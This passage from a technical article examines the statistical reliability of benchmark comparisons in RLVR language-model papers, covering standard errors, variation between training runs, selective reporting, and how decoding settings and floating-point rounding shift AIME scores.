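| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

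Either step alone removes a third of the error, and both together remove at least two thirds. With 30 problems instead of 164, standard errors grow by a factor of √(164/30), or 2.3. The standard errors in the last row would then be 2.3 to 4.7 points, a range that includes the 3.0 in the worked example. To be significant, an observed difference would need to be at least about 5 to 9 points, depending on the standard error.

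### Variants trained from the same checkpoint

This pessimism may be overstated, because RLVR papers usually compare models trained from the same checkpoint (a saved starting model), on the same problems and with nearly the same algorithm. Such models should resemble each other far more than two models from a public leaderboard do.

Wang's data support this for software tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Wang's noise table for models from training curves lists data noise of 1.8 points for a single model and 0.22 points for a paired difference. That implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the models' success rates. In one case, two training runs began at the same checkpoint and one stayed slightly ahead. With one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 paired standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints in each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors, which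 is clearly significant.

At a correlation of 0.99, the smallest true difference that thirty problems could detect is 5.6 points with 32 answers per problem, 3.3 points with 128, and 2.1 points with unlimited answers. An unpaired interval, which requires an observed lead of 15 points, would be much too strict for such a pair of models. In the evenly spread example, prediction noise falls to the level of data noise when the number of answers per problem reaches 2/(1 − correlation), which is 20 at a correlation of 0.9 and 200 at 0.99. The usual 32 answers may therefore be too few for very similar models.

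Well beyond that number, computing is better used on more problems than on more answers per problem. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, simulated a related test of whether an RLVR model falls behind its starting model in pass@k when k is large. With about a million answers in total, the test had 88% power with 4,000 problems and 128 answers per problem from each model, but 49% power with 1,000 problems and 512 answers per problem.

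Yang's results give some reason to doubt that different RLVR algorithms produce models as similar as Wang's checkpoints. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After long RLVR training, ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Splitting the answers into halves gave the same pattern, so it was not prediction noise. If training can shift the solve rates of two equally difficult problems so far in opposite directions, two algorithms might well shift the rates of different problems. Short training runs probably change solve rates less.

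Whether ConSPO's lead over SAPO is significant depends on the correlation. ConSPO leads on all seven tests in its table, which is better evidence than a lead on any one test. Wang suggests combining the leads by dividing each by its standard error, adding the results and dividing by the square root of the number of tests. With his U-shaped curve, the combined lead is about 1.7 standard errors if the correlation is 0.9, short of significance, and about 2.6 if it is 0.99, which would be significant. Readers can't work out the correlation from the published averages, but the experimenters could compute it from the answers they already have.

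### Whether harder problems make up for fewer

Some researchers accept very small tests because the problems are hard and nobody can guess the answers. Wang takes this argument seriously, since nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem.

He replies that such a test is informative only when success is very unlikely beforehand, and then the usual result is failure, which reveals almost nothing. Once models solve some of the problems regularly, their successes vary by chance as on any other test. AIME is well past that point for the models in these comparisons. A correct answer is good evidence that a model can solve that problem, but a model with ten correct answers isn't necessarily better than one with nine. The standard error depends on the success rates and the number of problems, and guessing is only one reason a success rate can fall between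 0 and 1.

Wang also points out that human examiners learn a lot from a few hard problems because they look at how the candidate solved them. An AIME score records only whether each answer is correct, however long the reasoning. Smaller and harder tests would probably need to get more information from each attempt.

### Why significant gains from small tests are too large

A test with low power often misses real gains and overestimates the ones it detects. In the worked example, a lead must reach 5.9 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, every significant result in the right direction is at least 2.9 times the true gain.

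Card and colleagues use two terms for the errors this produces. Type-M error is the factor by which significant results exaggerate the true effect on average, and Type-S error is the probability that a significant result has the wrong sign. The table gives both for the worked example, which has a standard error of 3.0 points.

| True gain | Power | Average size of a significant difference | Exaggeration | Wrong sign |
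|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 7.1 points | 7.1 times | 17% |
| 2 points | 10% | 7.3 points | 3.6 times | 4% |
| 3 points | 17% | 7.5 points | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 5 points | 38% | 8.0 points | 1.6 times | under 0.1% |
| 8.4 points | 80% | 9.5 points | 1.1 times | almost never |

The average significant result is 7 or 8 points whether the true gain is 1 point or 5, so the size of a significant result is a poor guide to the true gain. Larger tests can also exaggerate small gains. In an example by Card and colleagues, two classifiers agree on 90% of 500 items, and one is truly 2 points better. The power is about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

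A later experiment that finds a much smaller gain therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the first, because the gain may be real but smaller than the original paper reported.

Most RLVR papers run no significance test and print the highest score in bold. Choosing the highest score also favors lucky results, an effect called the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the tasks and ranking the models again. They estimated that the top scores were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate was 0.9 points, which is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

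The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of problems, so it can be large on a contest of 30. If a table compares eight equally good methods under the assumptions of the worked example, the top scorer will on average be about 3.0 points above its own true success rate and 3.5 points above the mean of the other seven.

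## Variation between training runs and the choice of what to report

The error estimates so far treat the two trained models as fixed, so they help to decide whether one model is better than the other. But researchers publish such comparisons to recommend an algorithm, and one algorithm can produce many different models.

Chance events during training can affect the final model. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers to it. In about 34% of runs, at least one answer is right and the model learns something from the problem. In the rest, every reward is zero and the group has no effect. After hundreds of steps, two runs can produce noticeably different models. Testing one of these models repeatedly measures it more precisely but gives no information about how the next run would turn out.

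### The training-run term

Suppose researchers train r models with the same algorithm, and each model answers the same n problems k times. The variance of the average score is

Var(average score) = T/r + D/n + I/(r × n) + P/(r × n × k)

- T is the variance between runs in the model's success rate over the whole imaginary collection of problems.
- D is the variance between problems in the success rate averaged over all possible runs, which produces the data noise.
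- I covers runs that are equally good overall but good at different problems.
- P is the variance of a single answer, which produces the prediction noise.

Only more runs reduce the first term. With one run per algorithm, T remains in full even if the test has thousands of problems. A comparison of two algorithms contains one such term for each, and testing both on the same problems does not cancel these terms.

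*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EAPO, a GRPO variant that adjusts the credit for each token according to how uncertain the model was at that point. It also measures how much scores vary across training runs and across repeated evaluations of one trained model. On AIME 2026, GRPO's avg@32 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three training runs but only 0.5 across three evaluations. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so it is safer to average the variances over all six methods and four contests. The resulting standard deviations are 0.87 points across training runs and 0.47 across evaluations. Subtracting the evaluation variance from the training-run variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from training itself. A single run's score would still have an error of about 0.7 points with unlimited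 answers per problem, while averaging three runs with 32 answers per problem reduces the combined error to 0.5.

These numbers are small, but large enough to change the order of methods with close scores. One such method, EntropyAdv, is GRPO with an added bonus for uncertain tokens. The table shows its lead over GRPO in points of avg@32, calculated from three sets of results by Yeo and colleagues that all use the same 4-billion-parameter starting model.

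| Contest | One run, one evaluation | Same run, three evaluations | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| AIME 2025 | +2.1 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
| AIME 2026 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| HMMT 2026 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

EntropyAdv beats GRPO on all four contests in the main results but loses on all four when scores are averaged over three runs. Re-evaluating the same models already produces much of the reversal. The change on AIME 2025 is larger than the reported evaluation noise would suggest, so something besides the sampled answers may have differed. A reader who saw only the main results would have ranked the two methods wrongly, or at least with far too much confidence.

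### What game-playing and robotics researchers learned

Reinforcement learning had this problem before it was applied to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that anyone using a standard significance test would have concluded they came from different algorithms.

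Papers on reinforcement learning for Atari games usually reported a handful of runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues used 100 runs per game and found that some published conclusions depended on which few runs the experimenters happened to get. They recommended reporting an interval that reflects the variation between runs, along with an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

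RLVR runs probably vary less than these because they all start from the same capable model rather than from random weights, but that doesn't mean the variation is negligible.

### Comparisons that repeated the training

Some 2026 papers did train each method several times. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) introduce VEPO, which adds a term to GRPO that favors correct answers the model rarely gives. They trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with both methods, using seeds 0, 1 and 2. VEPO's average over six test sets was higher than GRPO's with every seed, by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the smaller model and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 on the larger. Runs of the same method had standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.60 points. Even without pairing the runs by seed, the average lead is at least five standard errors on each model. Fu and colleagues claim only repeatability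 from three seeds, not strong statistical significance.

A fourth pair of runs would therefore probably favor VEPO on the same tests. The result on other problems is less certain because all three pairs were tested on the same problems, so any luck with those problems repeats in each pair. On the smaller model, AMC 2023 accounts for almost half of the total gain, while the gain on AIME 2025 is 0.1 points. The seed-by-seed results also compare VEPO only with GRPO, not with the five other methods in the main table.

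EAPO has larger leads. Over three runs on the 4-billion-parameter base model, it beat its strongest rival by 7.0 points on AIME 2024, 3.4 on AIME 2025, 2.3 on AIME 2026 and 3.7 on HMMT. Yeo and colleagues note that each gap exceeds the standard deviations of both methods. That is a weak criterion, because with three runs each, a gap of one standard deviation is only 1.2 standard errors of the difference. The lead on AIME 2026 would not be significant alone, but the other three would. Data noise doesn't overturn the result either. With a correlation of 0.9 between the models' success rates, it adds about 1 point of error to the average lead of 4.1 points over the 123 problems.

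The evidence is thinner for Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained extensively. Yeo and colleagues repeated their training runs on this model but compared only the rewards during training. Their contest scores come from one trained model per method, and on AIME 2024 EAPO trails a rival by 1.3 points, averaged over three evaluations.

*Let Credit Follow Computation* (Shi, Kang and Zhu, 2026) reports the most runs per method, with five seeds for each. Its algorithm, CompPO, is a form of PPO that uses the model's attention pattern to decide how much credit to pass back from later tokens to earlier ones. When Qwen3-4B was trained on difficult mathematics problems, CompPO finished at 61.4% on average and GRPO at 53.8%, and the worst CompPO run beat the best GRPO run by six points.

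The five seeds provide strong evidence about a set of 500 development problems, which is not one of the usual contests. They provide little evidence about CompPO's advantage on AIME, because Shi and colleagues tested only one model per method on the contests. They also used the 500 problems to choose the training settings, and an automatic controller monitored the score on them during training. With a single answer per problem, CompPO led GRPO by five problems on AIME 2024 and trailed by two on AIME 2025. Its average lead over seven test sets was 4.3 points, which fell to 1.5 against a single GRPO run with four times as many sampled answers per update.

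Wang found that scores from different training seeds can vary either more or less than ordinary sampling theory predicts. A standard error computed from one model's answers therefore can't replace repeated training. In CompPO's experiment, the scores varied less. The usual standard error for 500 problems with one answer each is 2.2 points, but the five GRPO runs had a standard deviation of only 0.7 and the CompPO runs 0.4. The usual formula includes noise from the choice of problems, which the runs share because they all answer the same ones. Scores can also vary more than predicted, because the formula leaves out differences in what the runs learned. The ten-point range that Liu and colleagues found when they changed the training problems would be hard to explain by sampling alone.

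### Repeating only the evaluation

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce *TGRL*, a method that samples some training answers at a low temperature and others at a high one, then learns from the difference in reward. To check its gains on small contests, they repeated the avg@16 evaluation with five seeds for TGRL and GRPO.

| Model | Contest | GRPO | TGRL | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 57.3 ± 3.8 | 64.2 ± 4.1 | 6.9 |
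| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 43.2 ± 1.8 | 48.7 ± 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 59.5 ± 2.5 | 65.3 ± 3.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 45.3 ± 2.6 | 48.3 ± 3.3 | 3.0 |

They conclude that the improvements are reproducible and robust to evaluation variance. Robustness to evaluation variance is a reasonable claim about the trained models, although the lead in the last row is smaller than TGRL's standard deviation, contrary to their statement that the gaps consistently exceed it. Reproducibility doesn't follow if each method was trained only once. If the TGRL run was unusually good, or the GRPO run unusually bad, TGRL would keep its advantage in all five evaluations.

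Seven of the eight standard deviations in the table seem too large. If the 480 answers in an evaluation are independent, the true standard deviation of its score can't exceed 0.5/√480, or 2.3 percentage points. Estimates from a small sample can exceed that limit by chance, but are unlikely to do so this often. Perhaps the seeds changed more than the sampled answers. If they were training seeds, the evidence for TGRL would be stronger than the paper's description of it suggests.

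### Choosing the best of many results

Repeated training doesn't help much if researchers run many experiments and report the most favorable. Suppose a team tries ten variants that are all as good as the baseline, and the measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. There is an even chance that at least one score will be more than 4.5 points too high. Each error has a 93.3% chance of staying below 4.5 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The largest of the ten errors averages slightly more, at 4.6 points.

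| Equally good variants tried | Apparent gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 7.5 |

Testing the winning variant again with new training runs and new problems would, on average, show no gain. Readers usually can't correct the reported gain themselves because papers seldom list every variant the researchers tried.

Sometimes the best variant is too far ahead for luck to explain. Yeo and colleagues tested nine ways of combining token uncertainty with right and wrong answers. The combination they adopted averaged 31.0% over six test sets, while the next best averaged 26.7%. It also came first on a model twice the size. Picking the best of nine results could produce a misleading lead of about a point, but it probably wouldn't produce both a lead of 4.3 points and first place on the larger model.

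The same bias arises when researchers choose a checkpoint by its test score. If ten checkpoints from one run are equally good and each has prediction noise of 1.3 points, as in the earlier example with 32 answers per problem, the best will look 2.0 points too good. Much of this bias cancels when every method gets the same number of tries, but less of it cancels when one method's scores fluctuate more than the other's. In the CompPO experiment, GRPO peaked at 56.2% and ended at 53.8%, while CompPO barely declined from its peak. CompPO's lead is therefore 5.5 points at the best checkpoints and 7.6 at the last. Shi and colleagues report both and treat the last-checkpoint comparison as the main result, which avoids choosing checkpoints by test score.

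Tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on AIME has a similar effect. Lin and colleagues compared five values for TGRL's higher temperature on a 4-billion-parameter model, using its combined AIME 2024 and 2025 scores among other measurements. They then reported results for larger models on the same two contests, which were no longer untouched tests of the method. The bias is probably small, because they picked the value that learned fastest, not the one with the highest peak, and they say they used no test set to choose checkpoints.

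Choosing which contests to report can help a method just as much. If a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, and the measured difference on each of seven test sets has a chance error of 3 points, the three most favorable sets will show an average gain of about 2.5 points. The choice could matter even more for CompPO, which gained 16.7 points on AIME 2024 but lost 6.7 on AIME 2025.

Researchers have started to use AI agents to search for GRPO variants, and an agent can try far more of them than a person would. If the agent ranks them by a noisy contest score, the top variant may rank first by luck, and the agent may then build its next variants on it. Noisy scores are acceptable for deciding what to try next, but supporting the final claim requires retraining both the winner and the baseline several times and testing them on problems that the search never used.

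### The cost of more runs

The usual objection to repeated training is that it takes too much compute. Fu and colleagues used more than 25,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, including tuning and the reproduction of rival methods. In the TGRL experiments, the 14-billion-parameter model took 13.8 hours to reach its best score within the time limit, or about 440 GPU-hours on the 32 GPUs listed for that setup. Four more runs of that length for each of TGRL and GRPO would take about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a full table has more than two methods. Few university groups have enough compute to do that for every comparison.

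The objection is much weaker for small experiments. Yeo and colleagues trained on a single GPU with LoRA. Each run sampled 128 answers in each of 100 rounds, or 12,800 answers, while one evaluation on their six test sets required 9,504. Training involves more than generating answers, but a group that can sample 32 answers to every test problem probably has the compute for a second run.

Using smaller models is therefore the most obvious way to save compute. However, the ranking may change with model size, as it did for DAPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO in the ConSPO experiments. A compromise is to repeat the training on a small model and check the result once on a larger one. EAPO came first at every size tested from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which supports extending its three-seed result beyond one model. The error bars in the comparison across sizes, though, reflect only variation in the sampled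 answers.

Using the same seeds for both methods can also make a few runs more informative. If a seed gives both methods the same sequence of training problems, a lucky sequence may help both, and part of its effect cancels in the difference. VEPO's three leads on the smaller model had a standard deviation of 0.17 points, compared with the 0.76 expected from unrelated runs. In the CompPO experiment, the five seeds finished in the same order under both methods, which has a probability of 1 in 120 if seeds have no shared effect. The benefit may not always be this large, since the models soon begin to write different answers, but pairing requires no extra runs.

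Using a separate selection set also takes little extra work. Fu and colleagues chose the strength of VEPO's extra term on held-out validation problems, so the six test sets did not influence that choice. This protects against settings that happen to suit the test problems, but not against a lucky training run, which may score well on both sets. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds addresses that problem. Shi and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings per method with one seed, then trained the chosen combination with four more. For both methods, the average of the four new runs was within a tenth of a point of the selected run's score.

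## Decoding settings, prompts, software and hardware

Yin and colleagues report an AIME 2024 score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that is 11.5 points higher than the one in the ConSPO paper. Both groups tested the same finished model on the same 30 problems, with 32 answers to each. Prediction noise in such a difference is only about 1.2 points, so the gap must come from the test conditions, which include the decoding settings, the prompt, the program that marks the answers, and the software and hardware that run the model.

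### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software converts these scores into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a temperature T changes the probabilities to

p_T(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/T)

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, those probabilities become 73%, 23% and 4% at 0.6, a common setting. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding, or "temperature zero".

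Top-p removes unlikely tokens by keeping only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 removes the third token, because the first two already total 96%. Their probabilities then rise to 76% and 24%.

A long solution requires sampling thousands of tokens. A low temperature reduces the chance that an odd token derails the reasoning, but it can also make the model repeat itself or take the same wrong approach on every attempt. The best temperature may differ between problems. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a different optimum for each AIME problem with the model Qwen3-4B, and no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning. Some of these optima are probably due to noise.

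### Length limits, prompts and answer parsers

The software stops generating when a response reaches the maximum length. A response cut off this way usually has no final answer, so it counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied this limit for several models and found that lower limits reduced scores. Responses close to their 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Even among responses that finished well within the limit, longer ones were less often correct, so some responses cut off by a lower limit would still be wrong under a higher one.

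A chat template surrounds the question with markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Instruction-tuned models learned to answer in this format, but base models learned mainly to continue ordinary text. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: the template with instructions for solving mathematics problems, the template with only the question, and the question alone. Instruction-tuned models did best with both the template and the instructions, and worse without a template. Some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without one.

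Even the first word of an answer can affect a model's score. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems, with 16 answers to each. The base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, 35% of the gain from training. Prediction noise in this increase is only about 0.7 points.

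The answer parser then has to find the final answer before marking it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and asked for the answer on a specific last line. One model scored 74.6% on mathematics but left out this line on 35% of the problems. It scored 92.2% on the problems where it wrote the line, but that figure may overstate its ability because it may have left out the line more often on hard problems. The scoring program searched the rest of the text when the line was missing, so a stricter parser could have produced a score below 74.6%.

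### Which differences exceed the noise

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how temperature and top-p affect scores, using the nine models and three tests from their seed experiment. They varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 with top-p at 0.9, then varied top-p from 0 to 1 with the temperature at 0.8. Scores changed by up to 15 points with temperature and up to 8 with top-p.

They also ran models on five compute clusters with different hardware. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model, an RL-trained version of the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and by up to 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Finally, they compared two evaluation frameworks, lighteval and evalchemy, which send the problems to a model and mark its answers. The smaller DeepSeek model scored 26.6% with both. S1.1-7B, a model trained on worked solutions, scored 22.2% with lighteval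 and 17.7% with evalchemy.

The table estimates the gap between the highest and lowest scores that chance alone would produce on AIME 2024. It assumes that single runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which is typical of these models, and that each score averages ten runs, the usual number in these experiments. The framework row instead uses three runs and the standard deviation of 3.2 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues report for S1.1.

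| What varied | Settings compared | Largest reported gap | Average gap from noise alone | Gap that noise exceeds 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 11 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Top-p | 11 | 8 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Compute cluster | 5 | 8 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Framework, S1.1-7B | 2 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 5.1 |

Only the temperature effect is clearly larger than noise. The 8-point gap for top-p is the largest among nine models, and the chance that at least one of nine would exceed 7.9 points by luck is about 37%. Higher top-p values generally improved scores across the tests, which is better evidence of an effect. The cluster result is borderline for the OpenRS model and could easily be noise for the 7-billion-parameter model. One framework produced 20 correct answers out of 90 and the other 16, which is weak evidence that the frameworks differ.

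The 15-point variation attributed to temperature may come partly from the lowest settings. At temperature zero, ten seeds give nearly identical answers, so averaging them removes little noise. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) tests only temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2, on a model that scores about 75% on AIME 2024. Across the four settings, scores varied by 1.4 points on that contest and by 4.2 on AIME 2025. The scores are multiples of 1/360, which suggests 12 answers per problem. With that many answers, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 3.5 points between the highest and lowest of four scores, so the results show no clear effect of temperature in that range.

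### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Lowering the temperature can turn prediction noise into data noise. This applies to greedy decoding, which is tempting because it seems to give the same answer every time. Miller illustrates the effect with a true/false test. Suppose that at temperature 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of these success rates is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong on the others. This raises the variance to 1/4.

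On 30 questions with one answer each, the standard error is 9.1 points with either greedy decoding or sampling at temperature 1. Sampling many answers per question at temperature 1 reduces it toward 5.3 points, but repeating a greedy answer leaves it at 9.1.

Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's other example, the model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, so it averages 67% at temperature 1. With greedy decoding, it correctly answers every question whose success rate was above 50%. Those are three quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%. The variance of the success rates also rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

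Greedy decoding gives only one solution per problem, and that solution may be unrepresentative. An AIME solution consists of thousands of token choices, and picking the most likely token each time may not lead to the model's most common answer.

### How a rounding error changes a solution

Even greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Most models run in 16-bit formats such as BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

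In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next.

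A GPU computes each token's logits from very long sums, which it may divide among many processors. How it divides them depends partly on the batch size, the number of problems it handles at once. With a small batch, splitting each sum keeps more processors busy. *CoRun* (2026) gives the example of four numbers, which a GPU might add as (a + b) + (c + d) at one batch size and one after another at a different batch size. The logits for one problem can therefore change slightly with the number of other problems in the batch. Changing the type or number of GPUs can have the same effect.

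These tiny changes matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs produced identical text up to a certain word. In one run, the probability of the next word was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". In the other, it was 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know". Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the solution can also differ, including the final answer.

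Researchers disagree about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation for ordinary text generation. The lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results, but changing the batch size changed the result. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests. The test is good evidence that parallel computation alone need not cause differences, and it implies that repeating an evaluation with the same hardware, software and batches should usually give the same answers.

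*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some changes in batch size left the results unchanged, and that updating the GPU software changed them only between some versions.

### How much rounding moves a score

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score across configurations, in percentage points. FP16 is a more precise 16-bit format than BF16, and FP32 is a 32-bit format.

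| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The two reasoning models write much longer answers, so there are more chances for a near-tie to change the outcome. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 produced more than one version of the solution to every AIME problem, and the versions first differed after about 46 tokens on average. Its score on MATH-500 had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point because that test has far more problems.

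In Hochlehnert and colleagues' experiments, ten runs of this model with random sampling had a standard deviation of 6.3 points. Changing the hardware under greedy decoding therefore moves the score about as much as changing the evaluation seed does under sampling. Reporting one greedy score avoids neither source of noise, and repeating the run on the same machine may not reveal the noise.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares BF16 with FP16 on the same hardware. Across six models, the two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts. With Qwen2.5-3B, the answers to 19% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Such changes can cancel out, so two evaluations can disagree on many problems and still have similar average scores. In an experiment with a smaller model, the text differed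 on 59 of 100 prompts. In 30 of those cases, the two most likely tokens were exactly tied in BF16 where the texts first differed.

Averaging many sampled answers makes the choice of hardware much less important. Across six configurations in BF16, the DeepSeek 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 with 64. Sampling noise alone would give about 1.6 and 0.8, so for this model on AIME, rounding may simply act like a change of seed. Yuan and colleagues, however, interpret their results as evidence that low precision adds variance to sampled scores.

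This also makes large hardware effects on a ten-run average less plausible, unless one cluster's software has a fault or a different setting. Hardware does affect the wording of outputs. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identified the type of GPU from greedy outputs with 100% accuracy for three models, but this doesn't imply that one GPU gives more correct answers.

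More precise arithmetic can make greedy results repeatable, but full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which cuts memory use by 34% compared with full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab's approach keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Like a fixed seed, these methods help others reproduce a score but don't make it a better estimate of the model's success rate.

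### Settings in published results

Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the AIME 2024 settings behind the published scores of 21 models. The table shows some of them.

| Models | Framework | Temperature | Top-p | Maximum tokens | Answers per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | not given | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR, FastCuRL | verl | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS1, 2 and 3 | lighteval | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 32 |
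| STILL-3 | custom | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | evalchemy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1 | lm-eval-harness | 0 | not given | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMR | custom | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| Oat-Zero | custom | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

The RL-trained models that started from DeepSeek's distilled model use the same temperature, top-p and length limit, so their scores are more comparable than the variety of frameworks suggests. LIMR and Oat-Zero differ more, with length limits less than a tenth as long. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math models, which Hochlehnert and colleagues also restricted to 4,096 tokens, so part of this difference comes from the models. The 64 answers for s1.1 at temperature zero should be nearly identical, so they add little information.

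### When a setting favors one method

Using the same settings for every model doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison. RL often sharpens a model's output distribution, concentrating more probability on the model's preferred tokens. Suppose at a decisive step the base model gives the right token a probability of 60% and the trained model gives it 90%. At temperature 1, the trained model leads by 30 points. With greedy decoding, both models always choose the right token, so the lead disappears. If the base model had instead given the right token 40% and a single wrong one 60%, greedy decoding would increase the lead from 50 points to 100.

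Zhang and colleagues found signs on AIME 2024 that the measured gain from training depends on how the base model is decoded. Their base model scored 16.7% with greedy decoding but 10.0% with sampling at temperature 0.6. The trained model scored 23.1% with sampling, which is 13 points above the base model's sampled score and 6 above its greedy score. The greedy score comes from a single run with five correct answers, and another set of samples from the base model averaged 12.5%, so the true effect may be much smaller. On MATH-500, greedy decoding and sampling differed by less than a point for this model.

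Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly with power sampling, which favors whole answers with high probability under the base model, whereas a low temperature favors likely tokens one at a time. Power sampling raised the base model's score on MATH-500 by 2.4 points, compared with 13.3 from RL, and gave no consistent gain on AIME. Sharpening alone therefore seems to explain little of RL's gains in this experiment.

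A token limit can favor or penalize a trained model, depending on how training changed the length of its answers. The same trained model averaged 6,504 tokens per answer, twice as many as the base model, under a limit of 8,192. A limit of 4,096 would probably have cut off far more of the trained model's answers. Conversely, a method that penalizes long answers, as DAPO does, may gain from a tight limit that cuts off other models' answers. If the starting model's answers are among those cut off, its low score makes it a weak baseline.

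The parser can also bias a comparison toward a trained model. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiments, RL reduced the share of answers without the requested last line from 24% to 2.5%. If the parser accepted only that line, much of this change would look like better mathematics. A more flexible parser would also accept many correct answers that the model had already found before training.

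## Baselines scored too low and unequal numbers of attempts

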